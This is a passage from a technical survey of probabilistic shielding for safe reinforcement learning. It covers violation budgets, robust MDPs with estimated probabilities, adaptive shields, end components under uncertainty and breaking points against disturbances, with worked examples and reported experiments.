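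In the chain, taking B at the first decision uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the entire budget. The next budget must then be 0, so the agent can take only A from then on. An agent that starts with A keeps its budget of 0.1 and can take B later.

The ship shows what happens when chance splits the play. Suppose the saboteur always puts out the light, so that only the captain makes choices. The floors are then 0 for the harbour, 0.3 for the bay and the strait, 0.6 for the reef and 1 for the wreck. The captain sets out with a budget of 0.4 and still has all of it in the strait. From there the ship reaches the harbour or the reef with probability 1/2 each, so the next budgets must satisfy

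1/2 × q_harbour + 1/2 × q_reef ≤ 0.4.

The reef needs a risk budget of at least 0.6. If the captain assigns it exactly that, up to 0.2 is left for the harbour. A captain who returns with 0.2 cannot sail again with certainty, since the bay requires 0.3, but can sail with probability 2/3 and otherwise stay in port for good, because 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. The first voyage then contributes a risk of 0.3. The second contributes 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1, because the captain has only an even chance of returning with any budget left. The total risk is 0.4.

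With a starting budget of 0.3, the captain can make one voyage and must then stay in port. This limit avoids the faults of both simple rules from the second section, one of which forbade even the first voyage while the other allowed any number.

### What the budget guarantees

The expected budget never rises, and the budget is 1 on the hazard. By the argument used for inductive bounds, the probability of ever reaching the hazard is at most the starting budget. The agent also always has a legal choice, because it can set every next budget to its floor and play the safest action under u. This choice does not raise the expected budget, since an update does not raise an inductive bound.

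The guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it holds from the first training run. But it limits the risk of each run separately. If the accepted risk is 1 per cent per run, a thousand training runs could still include ten accidents on average. An engineer who trains a real machine rather than a simulated one therefore has to consider the number of runs when choosing the accepted risk.

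Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the floor equals the true minimum risk, the best strategy with the shield earns as much reward as the best strategy that respects the accepted risk, even when strategies may depend on the whole history. If the floor is slightly too high, the agent may lose some reward, but this loss shrinks to zero as the floor approaches the true minimum, provided that some strategy has a risk strictly below the accepted level.

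The printed algorithm mistakenly defines the floor as a maximum over strategies, where the text correctly uses a minimum. A program that used the maximum would still be safe, because the maximum risk is also an inductive bound, but it would be nearly useless. In the ship example, the floor in the harbour would be 1, because a captain who always sails is certain to sink eventually.

### Experiments with the budget

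Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on the following tasks.

| Task | States | Accepted risk | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 steps |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 100 steps |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 steps |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 steps |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | more than 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 steps |

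In the bridge tasks, an agent crosses a grid with lava, and each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.04. In the streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer filled and counts as unsafe if it uses the fast setting more than 20 times.

They combined the shield with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm. They compared the result with plain PPO, and with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which are designed to learn the safety limit along with the task.

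The shielded agent respected the limit throughout training in every task, and it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward in the colour-bomb and bridge tasks. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, but much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where plain PPO immediately took the direct route and the shielded agent had to find a safer one. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the limit, but they earned less reward than the shielded agent in every task.

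Such strict limits may be especially hard for these two methods, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated some tests with an accepted risk of 0.5. CPO then found a nearly optimal strategy in the streaming task and the first colour-bomb task, though more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers computed it from the exact transition probabilities, while the other methods had to learn the dangers by trial and error.

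These tests also avoided the main difficulty described in earlier sections, because bloated end components (BECs) can't occur when only the controller makes choices. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that the end components in their tasks are trivial, which made the bound easy to compute. Research on guarantees for whole runs continues, for example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026).

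### Shields against an opponent

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, connected Tempest to Gymnasium, the usual interface between learning programs and simulated environments. They also added Tempest's first sound algorithms for turn-based stochastic games and built a collection of grid worlds for which a program generates the game model.

In one of these worlds, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught, and −0.01 for every step. The opponent in the simulation patrols a fixed route, but the shield's model allows it to move in any way, including chasing the agent. The threshold is 0, so the shield allows only actions certain to keep the agent from being caught.

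In Pranger and Könighofer's results, averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training. It never learned a good way to avoid the opponent, even though the opponent followed a fixed route.

This is good evidence that a worst-case shield can make a task easier to learn. It is weaker evidence of how well the shield would work with positive risk levels, because at a threshold of 0 the shield only needs the core, and no upper bound on the risk has to converge. The test also doesn't show how much reward the agent could earn against an opponent that actually pursued it, although the safety guarantee covers that case.

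The second experiment, without an opponent, used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The agent had to walk past lava on tiles where it slipped sideways with probability 0.1. Both shields forced the agent to keep some distance from the lava, and the shielded agent earned a high reward early in training with only a few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents.

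According to Pranger and Könighofer, the shield provably enforces the threshold whatever the environment does. This is true at a threshold of 0, because an agent that never leaves the core accumulates no risk. At 0.01, the claim is too strong for a whole run, because Tempest still evaluates each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Small risks can therefore add up, as they do in the chain of four decisions. A violation budget would fix this.

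### Five networks that pass the same test

A correct shield can still leave a system in poor condition. The network in Hsain and Almuhammadi's study, from the second section, has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker can spread along the links between them and, in most versions, destroy computers at most twice. The defender must ensure that the database and the backup are never both compromised or destroyed, and that at least three computers stay in operation. All five versions passed the safety test, but learning agents kept only 22.7 per cent of the computers clean in one version, compared with 80.7 per cent in another.

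The version with 22.7 per cent has links between nearly all the computers. The version with 80.7 per cent lacks one forgotten link, which in the original network lets the attacker jump directly from the gateway to the workstation. The cores of these two games contain 23,310 and 23,858 of the 150,000 states, and the shields leave the defender an average of 71 and 73 per cent of its actions, respectively.

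The attacker never broke the safety requirement in either network. But the requirement doesn't require computers to stay clean, and a compromised workstation still counts as in operation. Extra links let the attacker spread faster without giving it a way to force a violation, so they hardly change the core.

When Hsain and Almuhammadi allowed the attacker to destroy computers without limit, the share of actions left to the defender fell from 72 to 46 per cent, but the share of clean computers fell only from 53.9 to 47.5 per cent. In their model, the attacker can destroy only computers it has already compromised, so destruction never directly reduces the number of clean ones.

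A safety verdict therefore covers only the hazard as the engineer defined it. An engineer who needs at least two clean computers at all times should add this to the requirement and recompute the core. The learned figures can't replace such a guarantee because they are averages against one kind of trained attacker, and a better attacker might do more damage.

### Where bloated end components come in

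A budget shield for a game with an adversary needs only one change to the rules. The expected next budget has to fit into the current one for every action a of the adversary:

Σ_b κ(b) Σ_t δ(s, a, b)(t) · q_t ≤ q.

The proof stays the same and also covers players who move at the same time. The shield needs a floor u that is inductive for the game and close to the true hazard value.

The guard game shows why both properties matter. Suppose the owner of the site accepts a risk of 0.6 and rewards the guard for searching the grounds. If the guard searches with probability x and the attacker lurks, the hazard occurs with probability x. Otherwise play returns to the start state, where the budget must be at least u. The guard's choice is therefore legal only if

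x + (1 − x) · u ≤ 0.6.

The table shows the largest legal x for the upper bounds that deflation produces. The condition for a striking attacker is weaker in all these cases.

| Rounds of deflation | Upper bound u | Largest legal x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None, since u is above 0.6 |
| 1 | 2/3 | None, since u is above 0.6 |
| 2 | 5/9 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 14/27 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 41/81 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 1/2 | 0.20 |

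Without deflation, the bound stays at 1 and nobody can build a shield for this site at any accepted risk below 1. A floor that is too low is worse, because the shield can then allow more risk than the owner accepted. With u = 0.4, for example, the rule would let the guard search with probability 1/3 in the first round. If the attacker lurked through that round and then tossed the fair coin, the total risk would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

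For turn-based games, Tempest already connects shields with deflation, which lowers inflated bounds in end components. Its new algorithms build on the 2022 journal version of the method by Kelmendi and colleagues. For games with simultaneous moves, suitable bounds come from the method of Grobelna and colleagues in exact arithmetic, or from its variant that converges in every game. No published shield seems to use these bounds. The two lines of research suggest that they would work in one, but nobody has tested this.

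Such a shield would also have to restrict the agent to a set of allowed mixtures of actions, as the budget shield does, instead of a list of allowed actions. In the two-gate game, a guard who always chooses the same gate is certain to lose if the attacker expects it. A table like Tempest's would therefore give both of the guard's actions a risk of 1 and block them, although the right mixture keeps the risk below 0.6. In an MDP, the agent never needs to mix more than two actions at a time, because there is only one budget condition. With an adversary, there is one condition per adversary action, so the mixtures can be more complicated.

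### Too strict, too large or wrong

Könighofer and colleagues concede to critics of shields that an agent may learn something useful from dangerous situations, and that a strict shield can hide the best strategy. In one of their tests, a drone flew between buildings in a wind that could push it off course with probability 0.05. A shield with threshold 0 forced it to fly all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and got a higher reward than with no shield. A moderate shield can help learning because the agent wastes less time on routes that end in a crash.

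Jansen and colleagues suggest relaxing the shield whenever the agent stops making progress and tightening it again later. This may improve the reward, but it removes any guarantee of a fixed limit on the risk. A shield with a budget and an exact floor allows everything that the accepted risk permits. If it still seems too strict, the engineer can accept more risk, compute a tighter bound, or check whether the model gives the adversary powers no real opponent has.

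The size of the model is a harder problem. Hsain and Almuhammadi's model of five computers has 150,000 states, and each additional computer multiplies that number by five, so ten computers would produce about 470 million. The usual remedy is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. In Pac-Man, for example, the shield can ignore which dots the player has already collected. For one maze this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², and Jansen and colleagues then computed the shield in small pieces, each covering only what could happen within ten steps. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Tempest still stores every state separately, which restricts it to small models. If the players moved simultaneously, solving linear programs in every state would add more computation.

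Some details can't be left out of a shield's model. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and deadly at high speed. A model that records only positions does not distinguish these cases. The researchers prove that a shield must store one past position to limit speed, two to limit acceleration, and so on. With a thousand positions on the road, limiting acceleration can require a million combinations of past positions.

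A shield's guarantee, like a certificate's, depends on the accuracy of its model. If action B in the chain actually fails with probability 0.15, an agent with a budget of 0.1 may still take it once, and its risk is then 0.15. If a camera mistakes a wall for open road, the shield looks up the wrong state and may allow a collision.

For worst-case guarantees, Pranger and Könighofer recommend replacing doubtful probabilities with choices by the adversary. The shield then no longer depends on those probabilities, but it must assume that the adversary can blow the drone sideways at any time, even if such gusts are rare. A robust MDP is less extreme because it restricts the adversary to a given range for each uncertain probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shields for such models and requires that an agent that has obeyed the shield so far can always continue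 to obey it, whatever probabilities the adversary picks later.

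## Games whose probabilities are unknown

All the guarantees so far depend on known transition probabilities. Engineers usually have to estimate these from a limited number of trials. A robust MDP gives each action a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. After the agent picks an action, a second adversary, usually called nature, picks any distribution from that action's set. A strategy that keeps the risk below λ in this game does so for every combination of distributions in the sets, including the true one if the sets contain it.

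### From counts to a worst case

Suppose that in the ship example, an unsurveyed channel also leads out of the bay. In 100 simulated voyages through it, the ship sinks 10 times, runs onto the reef 30 times and reaches the harbour 60 times. The risks after these outcomes are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the channel's estimated risk from the observed frequencies is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.28. The channel therefore looks slightly safer than the strait, which has a risk of 0.3.

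But the frequency observed in 100 voyages can differ from the true probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain the true probability with at least a chosen confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, if the true probability were at the upper end of the interval, a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were at the lower end, a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur 2.5 per cent of the time.

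| Outcome | Risk from there | Voyages | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck | 1 | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.176 |
| Reef | 0.6 | 30 | 0.212 to 0.400 | 0.327 |
| Harbour | 0 | 60 | 0.497 to 0.697 | 0.497 |

To find the worst distribution, nature first gives every outcome its lower bound. These bounds add up to 0.759, and nature distributes the remaining 0.241 starting with the most dangerous outcome. It adds 0.127 to the wreck, which brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.114 to the reef. The worst-case risk is then 0.176 + 0.327 × 0.6, or about 0.372.

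At an accepted risk of 0.35, the channel would be acceptable under the point estimate but not in the worst case. If 1,000 voyages gave the same proportions, the worst-case risk would fall to about 0.307. The channel would then be acceptable, although the strait would still have the better guarantee.

The confidence has to cover all the intervals at once. Each of the three intervals may miss its true value with probability 5 per cent, so all three are correct with probability at least 85 per cent. In general, if a model has ψ transitions and each interval fails with probability at most τ, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For 95 per cent confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, τ has to be 0.00005, which makes the intervals about twice as wide as with τ = 0.05.

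### One chance in a thousand

Errors matter most when they concern whether a transition is possible at all. In the guard game, the state stays the same when the attacker lurks and the guard holds. Suppose the attacker in fact has a probability of 0.001 of slipping in unnoticed in each such round. An attacker who lurks forever then succeeds with certainty, because a search leaves the post open and holding eventually fails. The hazard value rises from 1/2 to 1, and the start state is no longer an end component. Over 100 rounds of lurking and holding, however, the attacker's chance of getting in is only 9.5 per cent.

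If the guard instead has a 0.001 probability of noticing and catching the lurking attacker, the hazard value falls only slightly, to about 0.499, but the end component disappears in this case too. Plain Bellman updates, which never lower the upper bound from 1 in the original game, now reduce it by 0.1 per cent at a time and bring it below 0.501 after 691 updates.

Data alone can't settle which game is being played. If 1,000 rounds of lurking and holding pass without incident, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of slipping in runs from 0 to about 0.0037. The true risk may therefore be 1/2, if the probability is 0, or 1, if it is 0.001. More uneventful rounds shrink the interval, but it always contains some positive probabilities, and any of them makes the risk 1, so the worst-case risk remains 1.

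A common remedy is to assume a known lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. If the lower bounds of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other outcome is possible. With p_min = 0.001, the guard would need about 3,700 uneventful rounds to rule out slipping in, at the same confidence. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the system.

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assumes that all distributions in an action's set allow the same transitions. The values then depend continuously on the probabilities, which makes algorithms with a reliable stopping rule possible. If the sets are also closed, it makes no difference whether nature fixes its probabilities once or changes them at every step. This matters because real probabilities are often constant, and the analysis would be too pessimistic if nature could gain by changing them.

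A small error in the transition probabilities can change the risk a lot, even where the risk is continuous in them. Suppose that at each step a machine fails with probability 0.001 and shuts down safely with probability 0.001. Its total risk of failure is 1/2. If the probability of failure is 0.003 instead and the probability of shutdown stays the same, the total risk is 3/4. When play stays in the same place for a long time, the ratio between the probabilities of the rare exits determines the risk, so these probabilities need a small relative error.

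Computing the sure-safe core or finding end components requires knowing which transitions are possible. The method of Grobelna and colleagues does both and also needs exact probabilities for its updates. Checking an inductive bound requires only the worst-case average for each action, not a separate list of possible transitions. But if nature may always add a small chance of the hazard, the only bound that passes the check is 1.

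*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that determine whether an agent can achieve its goal with probability 1, without fixing the possible transitions in advance. The algorithms make no assumptions about the structure of the model and only need answers to queries about the uncertainty sets. The experiments cover examples with up to thousands of states.

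### A shield for learned probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and three colleagues extend the violation budget to robust MDPs. The floor u, below which the budget may not fall, now has to be an inductive bound against nature. In every state s outside the hazard, it must satisfy

min_a max_{μ ∈ P(s,a)} Σ_t μ(t) · u(t) ≤ u(s),

where P(s,a) is the set of distributions from which nature picks after action a.

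The agent also has to count each action at its worst-case risk. With a risk budget of 0.35 in the bay, the captain can't choose the channel with certainty, because its worst-case risk is 0.372. But the captain can choose it with probability 0.69 and the strait otherwise, since 0.69 × 0.372 + 0.31 × 0.3 is just below 0.35. A shield built from the point estimate would assign the channel a risk of only 0.28 and allow it every time.

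The shield can also enforce rules that depend on past actions, for example that an agent may use a certain setting at most 20 times. A finite automaton keeps the count, and the shield treats each combination of system state and count as a separate state.

The shield is provably sound, meaning that every strategy that obeys it keeps the risk within the accepted level for all probabilities in the sets. It is also provably nearly optimal, meaning that for every strategy that is safe in the robust model, some strategy that obeys the shield earns almost as much, whatever nature does.

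How much the agent may lose depends on the floor. Let d be the largest amount by which the floor exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case risk, and let r be the difference between the accepted risk and the floor at the start. The loss is at most a share

ε = d / (d + r)

of the range of possible total rewards. With d = 0.001 and r = 0.019, this is 5 per cent. The formula makes sense if we imagine an agent that plays the safest strategy with probability ε, to save the budget that a slightly excessive floor costs it the rest of the time. If the floor is exact, nothing is lost.

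This comparison covers only strategies that are safe for the whole set. A strategy that is safe under the true probabilities but not under the worst ones remains forbidden until more data shrink the sets. If the shield uses a simplified model, near-optimality (but not soundness) also requires that each simplified history correspond to only one real history.

The confidence level and the accepted risk are separate quantities. Suppose the sets contain the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence and the accepted risk is 1 per cent. Before anyone collects the data, the probability that a later run ends in the hazard may be almost 6 per cent, because there is no guarantee if the sets miss the true probabilities. Such an error would affect every run, so the failures would not be independent. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra samples. In a model with 1,000 transitions, reducing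 the chance of this error from 5 to 0.05 per cent takes roughly 50 per cent more samples for intervals of the same width.

The researchers tested two versions each of a streaming task, a colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man. They sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times and set the overall confidence to 95 per cent. They compared a shield that used the exact probabilities, one that used point estimates, and two robust shields. They gave one robust shield the possible transitions, while the other inferred them from p_min.

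Both robust shields met the safety requirement whenever they could be built. With small and moderate samples, the shield based on point estimates often failed to meet it, although its agents often earned high rewards. With few samples, the robust sets were sometimes so large that no shield could meet the requirement, as in the slippery version of Pac-Man. As the samples grew, rewards under the robust shields approached those under the shield with exact probabilities.

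Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, too few to measure a small risk accurately, so the proof is a better reason to trust the robust shields than their lack of failures. The other shield's failures are more informative because they were frequent enough to appear in such small tests.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

These experiments relied on a simulator in which the researchers could try every action in every state, including dangerous ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can collect data only by acting, always starting from the same initial state. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

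Their program counts the outcomes of the agent's actions and recomputes the shield after every 1,000 runs. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent could then avoid the hazard for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95 under the worst probabilities in the current intervals. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability of avoiding the hazard is within 0.01 of the safest action's. It doesn't limit the total risk over a run, so small risks can add up.

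The main difficulty is that a cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would justify relaxing it. Suppose an action's risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield assumes 30 per cent and blocks the action. If nobody tries it, the interval never shrinks, and the action stays blocked even if its true risk is 10 per cent. An optimistic shield assumes 10 per cent and allows the action, but it will also allow some actions whose true risk exceeds the limit.

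Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield, but in 5 per cent of steps on average the agent ignores it and picks an action at random from all those available. The method is therefore meant to reduce accidents during training but doesn't guarantee any limit on them.

The default intervals have no statistical guarantee either. They start from an assumed range and narrow as observations arrive. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals with a 90 per cent guarantee, but these needed more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. A third method used point estimates that initially weight each possible outcome equally. In a task where an agent must walk around a predator, agents using this method almost never left the area around the start.

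The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many accidents during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. The benefit of shielding was clearest in two tasks. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping. The unshielded agent learned to take the risky road and had an accident in 40.1 per cent of runs, while the agent trained with the adaptive shield learned to take the safe one. In the gravity task, where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final strategy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of runs for the unshielded agent and in about 4 per cent with the default adaptive shield.

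These results depend strongly on how far ahead the shield looks.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads task, a shield that looks 75 steps ahead is no better than one that looks 6 steps ahead, because the roads are 100 steps long and the danger comes late. In the gravity task, each increase in lookahead makes the agent safer but reduces its reward. Using the infinite-horizon hazard value removes the need to choose a lookahead, but makes it more important to know which transitions are possible.

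The robust shield performed worst in an aircraft task, where another plane changes altitude at random. The final strategy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of runs, although the nominal limit was 5 per cent. Most of the time no action met the limit, so the shield fell back on the safest known actions. Familiar states had narrow intervals and therefore looked safer than unexplored ones, so the shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route, even if a safer one existed. An optimistic shield can lead to a safer final strategy in such cases, because the agent explores more before it settles on a route.

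Updating the shields more often didn't reliably help. In the predator task, agents whose shields changed every 250 runs ended up with 9.7 per cent unsafe runs, compared with 4.0 per cent for updates every 2,000 runs. Each new shield changes what the agent may do, so the agent has to adapt its strategy again.

### End components when nature picks the probabilities

An action's set may contain some distributions that keep play inside a region and others that let it leave. We therefore have to define end components by what nature can choose. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, do this after fixing the agent's strategy, so that only nature still makes choices. A set U of states is then an end component if it meets two conditions:

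- Closure: in every state of U, nature has a distribution under which the next state is certain to lie in U.
- Connectivity: using only such distributions, nature can bring play from any state of U to any other.

For example, suppose the probability of leaving a state lies between 0 and 0.001. The state is an end component, because nature can choose 0. If the lower bound is 0.0001 instead, the state isn't an end component, because play eventually leaves it whatever probability nature chooses.

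Asadi and colleagues assume that linear inequalities describe the sets, as they do for intervals. Linear programs can then test both conditions. The closure test sets the probability of every state outside U to zero and checks whether any permitted distribution remains. The connectivity test finds the largest probability that such a distribution can give to each possible next state. If this maximum is positive, nature can make that transition without risking an exit from U.

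The search for maximal end components works as follows:

1. Start with all states.
2. Remove every state that fails the closure test, and repeat this until all the remaining states pass.
3. Draw an arrow for each transition that passes the connectivity test.
4. Split the states into groups within which every state can reach every other.
5. If there is only one group, it is a maximal end component. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 to 5 for each group separately.

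One pass over a set of n states solves on the order of n² linear programs. The groups at the same depth of the recursion don't overlap, so each depth requires at most about |S|² linear programs for a model with |S| states. Each split produces smaller groups, so there are at most |S| depths. The total is on the order of |S|³ linear programs, so the search takes polynomial time.

For a plain safety requirement, nature gains nothing by staying in an end component outside the hazard. It can gain if the agent must complete a task or provide a service repeatedly, because staying there forever then counts as a failure. Asadi and colleagues find the end components in which nature can make the agent fail and compute the probability of reaching them. For a fixed agent strategy, both computations take polynomial time. To find the best strategy, their algorithm keeps improving the agent's choices until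 no improvement remains. It always finds the exact value but may need exponentially many iterations.

One could instead convert a robust MDP into an ordinary turn-based game. The sets are polytopes, shapes with flat sides and finitely many corners, and nature can do equally well by choosing only corners. But the number of corners can be exponential in the number of possible next states. In tests with a two-minute limit, the conversion failed on models with a few hundred states when each action had many outcomes, while the new algorithm solved inventory models with about 1,200 states. On a grid world with at most three outcomes per move, the conversion was roughly ten times as fast as the new algorithm and handled more than 10,000 states.

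### Simultaneous moves and unknown probabilities

He and Parker allow uncertain probabilities in games where both players move at once. For a safety requirement, nature, which picks the probabilities, has the same objective as the adversary, so the analysis can treat them as a single player. He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature picks the probabilities before or after the players choose their actions. Their algorithm can therefore find the worst distribution separately for each pair of actions, using the same greedy method as for the channel. It then solves the usual matrix game with the resulting averages.

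He and Parker also state that each player has an optimal memoryless strategy. The older snowball game is a counterexample for the player who wants to reach a target, but this error doesn't affect the safety guarantee.

They added the method to PRISM-games, a program for analysing stochastic games, and tested it on existing models after replacing each uncertain probability with a small interval. It usually took less than twice as long as with exact probabilities, even for models with more than two million states. In the largest Aloha model, which describes users who share a communication channel, the robust version was slightly faster because it needed fewer updates. Small errors can add up even in a short game. In a model of a radio user and a jammer, uncertainty of 0.01 in each direction lowered the guaranteed probability of sending enough messages from 0.77 to 0.71.

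The method requires every possible transition to have a positive lower bound on its probability. It also stops value iteration when the estimates settle, which doesn't give a reliable error bound. Deflation could in principle remove both limitations. If nature chooses among the corners of the sets, the robust game becomes an ordinary concurrent game in which the adversary has extra moves. Some corners may give a transition probability zero, but each corner is a known distribution, so the variant that converges in every game applies. The number of corners may make this impractical, and nobody seems to have tried it.

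### How many disturbances a strategy survives

A probability interval describes some faults poorly. A gust of wind or a stuck rudder may override the controller's decision, and engineers may have no idea how often this will happen. If they let the adversary override decisions at any time, almost every route may look unsafe. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) instead ask how many such disturbances it takes to break a strategy that otherwise meets its requirement, and call this number the breaking point.

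Suppose a drone must keep its risk of crashing below 0.3, and each gust makes it crash with probability 0.2. One gust leaves the risk at 0.2, but two raise it to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which breaks the requirement. The breaking point is therefore 2 in the worst-case measure, which counts the most disturbances that can occur in a run.

The other measure is the expected number of disturbances. The adversary can always send one gust and, if the drone survives, which happens with probability 0.8, send another with probability 0.625. The total risk is exactly 0.3, and the expected number of gusts is 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.5. The expected breaking point describes a wind that disturbs many flights. The worst-case number is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a drone can survive one fault.

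Grover and colleagues analyse a limit of k disturbances by adding a counter to each state that records how many remain. This produces an ordinary turn-based game with roughly k + 1 copies of the original. For a given memoryless strategy, they show that checking the expected breaking point takes polynomial time and checking the worst-case one takes polynomial memory. The strategy with the highest worst-case breaking point may have to count past disturbances, because a route that is sensible before the first disturbance may be too risky after it. In one of their examples, a strategy that counts has a breaking point of 2, which no memoryless strategy can achieve.

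If the drone also has to reach a target, the wind may have to blow infinitely often to keep it from getting there. The number of disturbances is then infinite, so Grover and colleagues measure the share of steps in which they occur. This second measure is unnecessary for safety requirements, because a crash happens after finitely many steps or not at all.

The breaking point can distinguish between routes that look equally good without disturbances, such as a short path beside trees and a longer one that keeps some distance from them. But the current definition weights all disturbances equally, so a light gust counts as much as an engine failure.
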